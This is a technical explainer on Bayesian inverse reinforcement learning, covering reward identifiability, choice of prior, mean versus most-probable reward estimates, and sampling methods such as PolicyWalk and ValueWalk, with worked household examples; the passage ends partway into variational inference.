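# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and reward uncertainty as a basis for safe behaviour

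## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why the answer is uncertain

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants from what they do. An IRL method takes a record of behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes or a helicopter pilot's control movements, and infers a reward function, a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and a machine searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

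Writing a reward function by hand is often difficult. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but getting it to keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind takes further tuning. It may be easier to record people who already do the task well. In a well-known early application, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

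Behaviour usually fits more than one reward function, so Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess.

### A household chore as a decision process

IRL usually describes the person's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states (the situations that can arise), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less. The transition probabilities are also called the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

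Suppose a person with a basket of wet washing has a choice in two states. In the first, the washing is wet, and the person can either use the tumble dryer, which finishes the job at once and gives a reward of 5 (dry clothes, less the electricity bill), or hang the washing outside, which gives a reward of −1 for the effort and leads to the second state, dry washing on the line. There the person can fetch it in, for a reward of 8, or leave it out for another day, for a reward of 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

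A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its return is the total discounted reward from following it. Hanging the washing out and then fetching it in has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. With a wet basket, hanging the washing out has a Q-value of 6.2 and using the dryer has a Q-value of 5, so the best policy is to hang it out. Regret is the difference between the return of the best policy for the true reward and the return of the policy actually followed, so someone who always uses the dryer has a regret of 6.2 − 5 = 1.2.

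Regret is a better measure than the numerical difference between two reward functions, because functions with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. It is also better than counting the states in which two policies disagree because, as Arora and Doshi point out, a wrong action in a single state can ruin the whole task.

### The inverse problem

Control theorists studied this question before machine learning researchers did. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law (a fixed rule for steering a system) and asked for all the performance indices under which it would be optimal. He answered this for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the problem to machine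 learning as inverse reinforcement learning, partly to model human and animal behaviour.

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for inferring a reward. They argued for inferring the reward instead of simply copying the policy because a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour. Russell had already argued that it also transfers better, since a copied policy may be useless after a small change in the dynamics, whereas the person's preferences stay the same. Much of the later theory concerns whether an *inferred* reward function transfers as well as the person's actual one.

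### Too few demonstrations

People do not always choose the best action, so IRL needs a model of how they choose. A common model treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q-value). The rationality coefficient β expresses how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. With β = 1, the person above hangs out the washing on about 77% of washdays.

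Suppose a second household differs only in that a dryer load is worth 7 to it, which makes the dryer its best choice. It will still hang the washing out on about 31% of washdays, so a single demonstration of someone hanging out washing could easily come from either household. But fifteen such choices in twenty washdays are about 3,500 times as probable in the first household as in the second. More data removes this kind of uncertainty.

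### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Other uncertainty stays however long one watches. The technical term is identifiability: a reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out.

The simplest problem is that a reward function of zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so any behaviour counts as optimal. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, because the ranking of the policies stays the same. Perfectly optimal behaviour gives very little information about the rewards. In the example, the person would hang out the washing every time whether the dryer was worth 6 or −100.

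Noisy choices are more informative, since they depend on the size of the gap between Q-values and not only on its sign. A person with zero reward everywhere would use the dryer half the time, and the choices made over twenty washdays can make that hypothesis implausible. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the constant-reward example for giving the false impression that IRL can never identify a reward. Rescaling also becomes detectable, since doubling every reward would raise the share of washdays on which the person hangs the laundry out from 77% to 92%. But this works only for an observer who knows β, because doubling the rewards and halving β produces the same choice probabilities.

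Potential shaping is harder to get rid of. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, its "potential", with zero for the finished state. Then add to the reward of every transition from s to a next state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the wet basket has potential 2 and the dry washing on the line has potential 10. The reward for hanging the washing out becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6, and the reward for fetching it in becomes 8 − 10 = −2. The full set of numbers follows.

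| State | Action | Reward | Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet basket | Use the dryer | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wet basket | Hang out | −1 | 6.2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Dry on the line | Fetch in | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Dry on the line | Leave for a day | 0 | 7.2 | −1 | −2.8 |

The original rewards describe a person who finds hanging out washing a chore and is glad to have dry clothes. The shaped rewards describe someone who enjoys hanging it out and dislikes bringing it in. But shaping lowers both Q-values for the wet basket by exactly 2, and both for the line by exactly 10. Along any path the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. The best action and the Boltzmann probabilities therefore stay the same. The ratio, which was 3,500 to 1 for the two households, is exactly 1 to 1 for these two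 reward functions, however many washdays are observed.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping of this form always preserves the optimal policies, and that no other added reward is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the dynamics. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains in the reward when the environment is fixed and known. They assume a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person also gets a bonus for varying their actions. For any observed policy, one can choose any value for each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both the policy and those values. The washing task, for example, has four reward numbers, and behaviour supplies one independent number in each of the two states, which is how often the person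 prefers one action to the other. That leaves two numbers free, corresponding to the two potentials. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables of states to very general state and action spaces.

### When the environment changes

Uncertainty about the reward need not matter if the machine will work in the same environment as the person. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compared the ambiguity that different kinds of data leave about the reward with the ambiguity that different uses of the reward can tolerate. They found that in a fixed environment, unlimited demonstrations from an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational person are enough to compute an optimal policy. The demonstrations rule out the zero reward, provided they show which actions the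 person never treats as best.

The difference between the two reward functions matters if the person moves to a rainy town where, three times out of four, a shower soaks the washing and it ends up back in the basket. Under the true rewards, the dryer is now the better choice, because it is still worth 5 while hanging out is worth about 4.2. A machine that has learned the shaped rewards from the table, as a value for each state and action, will keep hanging out the washing, because each attempt earns 6 whether or not anything dries. Under the shaped rewards, hanging out is worth about 17 and the dryer 3. Under the true rewards, this policy has a return of about 2.5, a regret of roughly 2.5, even though both reward functions predicted the person's behaviour in the old town equally well.

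Shaping is harmless under any dynamics if the reward function also depends on the next state. The shaped reward for an attempt that ends in rain would then be −1.2 instead of 6, and the machine would switch to the dryer. But in the old town hanging out never led back to a wet basket, so demonstrations there give no information about the reward for that transition, and the learned value could equally be −1.2 or 100. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally: wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the learned reward can take any expected value and still fit the original data. Positive rescaling, by contrast, is harmless in the new town too, since it never changes which policy is best.

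The remedy is to watch the person in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same reward function under two sufficiently different dynamics, or under two discount factors, determines it up to an added constant, which makes no difference in a task that never ends. Observing washdays in the rainy town would distinguish the two reward functions in the table, but would still leave one of the two numbers free, because raising both potentials by the same amount has the same effect on the rewards in either town. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations that recover the reward have to be well conditioned, or small errors in the estimated behaviour will cause large errors in the reward.

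Behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward function. If the task has a deadline and the reward function does not change over time, choices just before the deadline depend only on immediate reward, and each step further back adds one more step of future reward. Kim and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for identification when the dynamics are deterministic. They also show that it can fail when the dynamics are random. In their counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the person does, so a person who strongly prefers one state behaves just like a person who is indifferent.

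Fully identifying the reward may also be unnecessary. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), environments whose transition matrices are linearly independent guarantee that the reward will transfer, even if it remains partly ambiguous. Because expert time is expensive, the open practical question is now which environments to use. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers algorithms that choose among a fixed set of available dynamics, with guarantees on the number of demonstrations they need.

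### What a single estimate hides

An algorithm that must return one reward function needs a way to break the tie. Ng and Russell chose the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This convention is sensible, but it provides no evidence about the person. The estimate looks the same after one washday as after a thousand, and a reader can't tell from the four shaped rewards that they are safe to use in one town but not in the other.

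A distribution that includes both reward functions does contain that warning, since the two recommend different actions once it starts to rain. But it doesn't show which is right, because when two reward functions predict the same behaviour, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged from the prior (the distribution before any evidence). If the prior gives the true reward function zero or almost zero probability, the problem will be as hidden as it is with a single estimate.

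Russell has since made uncertainty about the reward a principle of design. In *Human Compatible* (2019) and the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell writes that a machine can correctly average over the possible rewards and pursue the average as if it were certain, but only if the uncertainty can never be resolved. If more evidence may arrive, the machine has a reason to look for it and, he argues, to defer to people.

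In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) describe Bayesian IRL as one possible way to put these principles into practice. The machine starts with a prior over reward functions, which represents its initial uncertainty. It updates this prior to a posterior using demonstrations by a person who acts approximately optimally. It then uses the posterior to derive an apprentice policy that should perform well under the person's unknown reward function.

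## From demonstrations to a probability distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method its standard form. They treat each action a person takes as evidence about the reward function, and combine the evidence with a prior by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

R is a reward function, and D is the demonstrations, a list of states with the action the person took in each. P(R) is the prior. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if R were the true reward function. P(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every R and only makes the posterior probabilities, P(R | D), add up to one.

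### The lawn example

Suppose a robot is carrying shopping from a gate to a house across a lawn from it. Going round the lawn has a reward of 0. Crossing it saves time and has a reward of +2 if crossing is harmless, but −8 if it is harmful (the owner may have just sown new grass, for instance). The robot's prior gives each possibility a probability of one half. The task ends at the house, so the Q-value of each action is its reward. Crossing has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −3, so with no other evidence the robot should go round.

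The robot then sees the owner, who knows the state of the lawn, walk across it. If the owner is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.25, the probability of crossing is 0.62 when crossing is harmless and 0.12 when it is harmful. The equal priors cancel, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of harm of 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.62), or about 0.16. A second crossing lowers this probability to 0.035.

| Crossings seen | Probability of harm | Expected value of crossing | Expected regret if the robot crosses | Expected regret if it goes round |
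|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 1.65 | 0.28 | 1.93 |

Crossing becomes the better choice once the probability of harm falls below 0.2, so here a single demonstration is enough to change the robot's policy. If the owner had gone round instead, the probability of harm would have risen to 0.70. That is a smaller change in the odds, because a crossing is 5.2 times as probable on a harmless lawn as on a harmful one, while a detour is only 2.3 times as probable on a harmful lawn as on a harmless one. The ratios differ because larger mistakes are rarer under the Boltzmann model, and crossing a harmful lawn loses 8 in reward while going round a harmless one loses only 2.

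### The likelihood

For a person in state s, the Boltzmann model gives action a the probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s, and the Q-values are those for R. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward, and is not exploring to find out what works. They also assume that the person's policy stays the same over time. Given R, the choices are then independent of one another, so the likelihood of all the demonstrations is the product of the probabilities of the single actions. The demonstrations need not form a complete run of the task. As Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, even disconnected pairs of states and actions will do.

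The denominator depends on the reward function, although Ramachandran and Amir write it as a normalising constant and leave it out of a later proof. Without it, a reward function could gain probability just by making every action more valuable, including the ones the person didn't choose. In the lawn example, omitting the denominator would lower the posterior probability of harm after one crossing from 0.16 to 0.08. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) and most later papers write out the denominator in full as a sum.

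The rationality coefficient β controls how much each action counts as evidence. The table shows what one crossing of the lawn would imply at four values of β.

| β | Chance of crossing if harmless | Chance of crossing if harmful | Probability of harm after one crossing | Expected value of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.36 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
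| 1 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 2.00 |

When β is zero, the demonstration carries no information and the posterior equals the prior. In the limit of infinite β, one crossing proves that the lawn is harmless, and the method cannot handle mistakes. If the owner crossed on Monday and went round on Tuesday, both reward functions would have a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. A finite β avoids this, although a wrong value will make the posterior too confident or too cautious.

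The full probability of a demonstration also includes events outside the person's control. If someone hangs out the washing and it rains, the probability of rain is the same whatever the person wants, so it multiplies the likelihood of every reward function by the same factor. As Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels. The transition probabilities still affect the result through the Q-values. For example, hanging out the washing is stronger evidence of a dislike of the dryer in a rainy town than in a dry one, because the washing is less likely to dry.

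*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) uses a finite set of candidate reward functions, as in the lawn example, but its likelihood gives all the optimal actions in a state one probability and all the others a lower one. This is simpler to analyse, but it ignores the size of a mistake, so the robot would learn the same from a crossing whether a harmful crossing was worth −8 or −0.8.

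Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on simulated demonstrators who don't quite fit the Boltzmann model. They generated random decision processes with between 10 and 1,000 states and used two kinds of demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, Bayesian IRL recovered rewards and policies substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

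### Choosing a prior

The lawn example has only two possible reward functions. Usually there are infinitely many, and the prior is a probability density over lists of numbers, with one number for each state or each feature of a state.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between a lowest and a highest reward when nothing else is known about the rewards. For tasks in which most states matter little, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace prior, both peaked at zero. The Laplace prior suits sparse rewards better because its sharper peak and heavier tails give more probability to reward functions in which most states have rewards near zero and a few have large ones. For tasks with a goal, they propose a Beta prior with a peak at each end of the range, since a few states should have high rewards and most of the others low ones.

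All these priors treat each state separately, but states are often related, and a prior can encode that. In an adventure game, for example, whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure, so states that then differ only in the door should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir encoded this with an Ising prior, a model from physics in which neighbouring sites influence each other. In their simulated dungeons, it recovered the rewards significantly better than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

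The range of the prior also matters. Rescaling a reward function leaves the optimal policy unchanged but rescales every regret, so a bound like "the regret is at most 3" has no definite meaning without some limit on the scale. Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. In the washing example, if all four rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, hanging the washing out is the best action in about 73% of cases. This is because the dryer ends the task at once, while hanging the washing out leads to a second state where the person can pick the better of two further options, and can even collect a reward every day by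 leaving the washing on the line. A robot with this prior would expect people to hang out their washing before it had seen anyone do so.

Lazzati and Metelli instead propose a prior that is uniform over all reward functions for which the value of each state, and the amount by which each action falls short of the best one, stay within fixed limits. This makes the policies they consider equally probable. When the person's policy is known, the posterior mean reward of an action is, up to scale, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the person's most frequent action in the same state. For the washing household, this gives 0 for hanging the washing out and −1.2 for the dryer.

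But a robot planning with these numbers in the rainy town would hang the washing out no matter how often the rain soaked it, even though the dryer is the better choice there. Lazzati and Metelli observe the same tendency in their simulations, where the resulting policies largely repeat the demonstrated actions. A prior that is neutral between policies in one environment can still be a poor guide to what the person wants in another. As with the shaped rewards, more data from the original town will not correct this.

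### The mean reward and the most probable reward

A robot with a posterior over reward functions still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the optimal policy for the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probability.

The proof starts from the formula for regret, in which the best achievable return depends on the true reward function but not on the robot's policy. Minimising expected regret is therefore the same as maximising expected return. For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. Averaging this sum over many reward functions gives the same result as computing it once with the average rewards, so the robot can average first and then plan once with any standard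 planning method. Lazzati and Metelli show that this still holds when the robot works in a new environment or under constraints such as a limited budget.

After one crossing, the mean reward for crossing the lawn is 0.39, so the robot crosses. Its expected regret is 1.29, because there is a 16% chance that crossing is a mistake with a reward of −8. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) also plans with the mean reward and acknowledges that this disregards uncertainty. The method treats a certain reward of 0.39 and a gamble between +2 and −8 with the same mean as equally good.

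The main alternative, the most probable reward function (the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate), can lead to a different action. Suppose the owner crosses the lawn once and goes round once. The probability of harm is then 0.31. Crossing is harmless under the most probable reward function, so a robot that planned with it would cross. But the expected value of crossing is −1.09, and a robot that planned with the mean would correctly go round. Ramachandran and Amir preferred the mean partly because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest.

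Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable reward instead of the posterior mean. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy is to try to move right everywhere. They gave the method the optimal action for every state and the three middle rewards, and used a Gaussian prior centred on the true values of the other two, limited to rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean still stayed at the left end. With a uniform prior, it was wrong in two states. The most probable reward gave the true optimal policy with both priors.

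This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's proof. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so any average of them also makes that policy optimal. If the posterior contained only reward functions that fitted the demonstrations perfectly, the mean would fit them too. But with a finite β, the posterior also gives some probability to reward functions under which the demonstrator made mistakes, and these can move the mean outside the set. Departing from the demonstrations may be justified if the person makes mistakes at the assumed rate, but if the expert is faultless, the departure means that β is too low.

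Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in larger grids, using ten demonstrations of 50 steps. With the Gaussian prior that had generated the true rewards, the most probable reward gave lower regret than the mean in all four settings where both methods produced results. The difference was large in one setting (0.16 against 2.21) and modest in the others (0.77 against 0.90, for example). With a uniform prior, the most probable reward did better in three of the four. In theory, the mean should do at least as well on average when the prior is correct, but these demonstrators were optimal rather than Boltzmann-rational, and the mean was estimated from a finite sample.

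They also show, more generally, that several earlier IRL algorithms that return a single reward function, including the widely used maximum entropy method, are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior and likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown this for Ng and Russell's algorithm, which corresponds to a Laplace prior when the person's policy is optimal and fully known. So these methods implicitly assume a prior, even though their users may not have chosen one.

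### Features missing from the demonstrations

Suppose the robot later works in a second garden, where a flower bed is in the way. Crossing the bed is also worth +2 if harmless and −8 if harmful, and the robot's prior again gives each a probability of one half. Because the first garden had no flower bed, two reward functions that differ only in the value of crossing the bed would give the owner the same Q-values there, and the same probability of crossing the lawn. If the prior treats the bed and the lawn as independent, the probability that crossing the bed is harmful therefore stays at 0.5, however many times the robot has seen the owner cross the lawn. The expected value of crossing the bed is still −3, so the robot goes round.

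The result changes if the prior links the bed and the lawn. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that they are either both harmless or both harmful. If the owner crosses the lawn once, the probability that crossing the bed is harmful falls to 0.30, and a second crossing lowers it to 0.22. It cannot fall below 0.2, however many times the owner crosses the lawn, because even if the lawn were known to be harmless, the bed would still have a 0.2 probability of being harmful.

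The feature also has to be missing from the owner's options, not just from the path the owner took. If both routes are open and the lawn is known to be harmless, an owner who picks the lawn provides some evidence that crossing the bed is harmful, raising the probability of harm from 0.5 to 0.61.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to a different kind of evidence, a reward function written by a designer. In the paper's example, the designer considered only grass and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour in the environments the designer considered, so the robot should treat them as equally probable, whatever value the designer's formula assigns to lava.

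Keeping the uncertainty is not enough to make the robot avoid the lava. Under a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero, an unseen feature has a mean reward of zero, so a robot that plans with the mean treats it as harmless. The robot in the second garden avoids the flower bed only because its prior makes the possible harm larger than the possible gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the posterior with a risk-averse planner.

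A few demonstrations can leave most of an environment in this position. Bajgar and colleagues tested Bayesian IRL on 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps each, which together covered at most 25 squares. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward. The policy based on the posterior mean earned 75 under the true reward and an average of 112 under the posterior. The truly optimal policy, which scores 100 under the true reward, averaged only 64 under the posterior because it didn't avoid squares that the demonstrations had left uncertain.

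### Rewards that depend on history

So far, the reward has depended only on the current state and action. But a lawn might recover from one crossing a day and not from two, so the reward for crossing would depend on whether someone has already crossed that day. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) extends the method to such cases with reward machines. A reward machine is a small set of memory states, with rules for moving between them and assigning rewards as events occur. Two memory states would be enough for the lawn, "not yet crossed today" and "already crossed today".

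Each demonstrated action must now come with a record of the events before it. For every candidate machine, Topper and colleagues use this record to work out which memory state the machine would have been in at each step. They then combine the physical state and the memory state into a single state. The reward depends only on this combined state, so the Boltzmann likelihood and Bayes' rule apply as before. Their prior favours simple machines, in which most events bring no reward and leave the memory unchanged.

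Topper and colleagues tested the method on three small grid tasks. In one, the expert had to fetch coffee and take it to an office without bumping into decorations, so reaching the office earned a reward only if the expert was carrying coffee. The learned policies matched the expert on one task and did better on the other two, because the expert made random mistakes that the learner did not repeat. On coffee delivery, the learned policy earned an average reward of 0.68, compared with the expert's 0.55. The method needed between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations for each task, and they specified the number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance.

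Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable machine, because it is unclear what the average of two machines would be. One could still average a policy's *return* over many machines, but finding the policy with the highest average return would require tracking the memory states of all the machines at once. Their method therefore lacks the posterior mean's guarantee of lowest expected regret, and it outputs a machine with no measure of how uncertain the choice was.

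## How the posterior is computed

The posterior in the lawn example is easy to compute. There are only two candidate reward functions, so the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms, and the task ends at the house, so each Q-value is simply a reward. Most tasks have neither advantage. A grid of 64 squares with ten possible rewards per square has 10⁶⁴ candidate reward functions, too many to list, and computing the likelihood of each one requires solving a planning problem to find its Q-values.

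Planning is slow because the Q-values depend on one another. The value of an action now depends on the best action in the next state, whose value depends on the state after that. A planner usually starts with a guess and revises it until the values stop changing. This is quick on a small grid, but some tasks need a neural network to represent the Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that training one such network can take hours, and the inference would have to repeat that training thousands of times.

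### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir sample candidate reward functions instead of listing them all. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that moves through the space of reward functions, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The reward functions it visits serve as samples, and their average estimates the posterior mean.

1. Start at a random reward function on a grid of points a distance δ apart, and find its optimal policy.
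2. Pick a neighbouring point at random as the proposal.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the policy's own choice, the policy is out of date. Improve it, starting from the old policy, until it is optimal again.
5. Divide the posterior probability of the proposal by that of the current point. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to the proposal. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
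6. Return to step 2.

Only the ratio in step 5 matters, so the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels and nobody has to compute it.

In the washing example, suppose the data are a single day on which the person hung the washing out, with β = 1, a uniform prior and δ = 1. The chain is at the true rewards and proposes raising the value of the dryer from 5 to 6. Hanging the washing out is still the best action, with a value of 6.2, so the policy doesn't change. The probability of hanging it out falls from 0.77 to 0.55, and the chain accepts the move with probability 0.72. If the chain then proposes 7, the dryer becomes the best action and step 4 updates the policy. The probability of hanging the washing out falls to 0.31, and the chain accepts the move with probability 0.56.

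Steps 3 and 4 avoid most of the planning. For a fixed policy, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so evaluating a new proposal takes only some arithmetic. The planner runs again only when the optimal policy changes, and the new policy is usually so close to the old one that a few rounds are enough.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the chain needs grows only with the square of the number of states N, provided that the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because one can scale the mean reward back up afterwards. But the likelihood depends on the rewards only through their product with β, so shrinking the rewards without changing β amounts to assuming that the person chooses almost at random. If β rises to compensate, the number of steps given by the same proof grows exponentially with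 N.

### From Q-values back to rewards

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which rewards would have produced them. The Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the value of the next state, gives the answer directly:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

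where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In the washing example, the Q-value of hanging out is 6.2 and the best Q-value on the line is 8, so the reward for hanging out is 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1. Leaving the washing on the line has a reward of 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0. The dryer and fetching the washing in both end the task, so their rewards equal their Q-values, 5 and 8.

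Deriving rewards from Q-values takes little computation because every term on the right-hand side of the equation is already known. To compute Q-values from rewards, a planner has to solve for all the Q-values together, because they appear on both sides of the equation, once inside a maximum. ValueWalk computes the likelihood from the proposed Q-values and the prior from the derived rewards, without any planning.

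The prior is a density over rewards, but the chain moves through Q-values, and a region of Q-values can differ in volume from the corresponding region of rewards. The density therefore needs a correction factor, the determinant of the matrix that turns Q-values into rewards. In the washing example, this factor is 1 for reward functions that favour fetching the washing in from the line. For those that favour leaving it out, the factor is 0.1, because the person then collects the same reward every day for ever, so a change of 1 in the Q-value corresponds to a change of only 0.1 in the reward. Without the correction, the chain would give this second group of reward functions ten times too much weight. Bajgar and colleagues include the factor in their algorithm and prove that the samples follow the true posterior in the long run. They also remark that omitting the factor made no significant difference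 in practice, though this evidently depends on the task.

The simpler calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant points that still have a good chance of acceptance. PolicyWalk's small random steps produce long runs of nearly identical samples. To separate the effect of the simpler calculation from that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Bajgar and colleagues also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw from the posterior.

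| Method | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as the original method, PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of 13, and computing rewards from sampled values, rather than values from sampled rewards, accounts for a factor of 24. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk nearly three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Bajgar and colleagues compared the samples themselves on the nine-square grid and found no significant differences between the two methods.

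The samples from that small grid also show what a posterior over rewards can look like. The demonstrator walked around an obstacle to a goal square that ended the task. The goal's true reward was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values, since a person might head for the exit to escape something worse. In those samples the other squares had negative rewards too. The rewards of different squares were sometimes tightly correlated, and several of the distributions were skewed. A method that gave each square an independent normal distribution would miss both the correlations and the skew.

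For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values, and compares the implied rewards with the prior at a chosen set of points. It reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the main competing method on three standard control tasks, including Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. But training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for the competing method, and the networks had at most two layers of 24 units.

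### Borrowing the likelihood from other tasks

In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) avoid Q-values, so sampling involves no planning. Their method, kernel density Bayesian IRL, needs demonstrations from several earlier tasks with known reward functions. It estimates how probable an action is under a candidate reward function from similar actions in similar states in the earlier data, giving more weight to tasks whose rewards resemble the candidate.

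The method works well when the reward has few parameters. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, Mandyam and colleagues compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 demonstration samples, the method's regret was equal to or lower than that of a faster approximate method. On a five-by-five grid with a separate reward for each of the 25 cells, the posterior mean indicated the right goal but had errors elsewhere. When there are many parameters, hardly any earlier task will be close to the candidate reward in all of them, so similarity is a poor guide. The method also assumes that the rewards for the earlier tasks are already known.

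### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. One picks a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters until the chosen distribution q is as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence from the posterior is itself hard to compute, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising another quantity, the evidence lower bound:

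average of log P(D | R) under q − KL(q ‖ prior).

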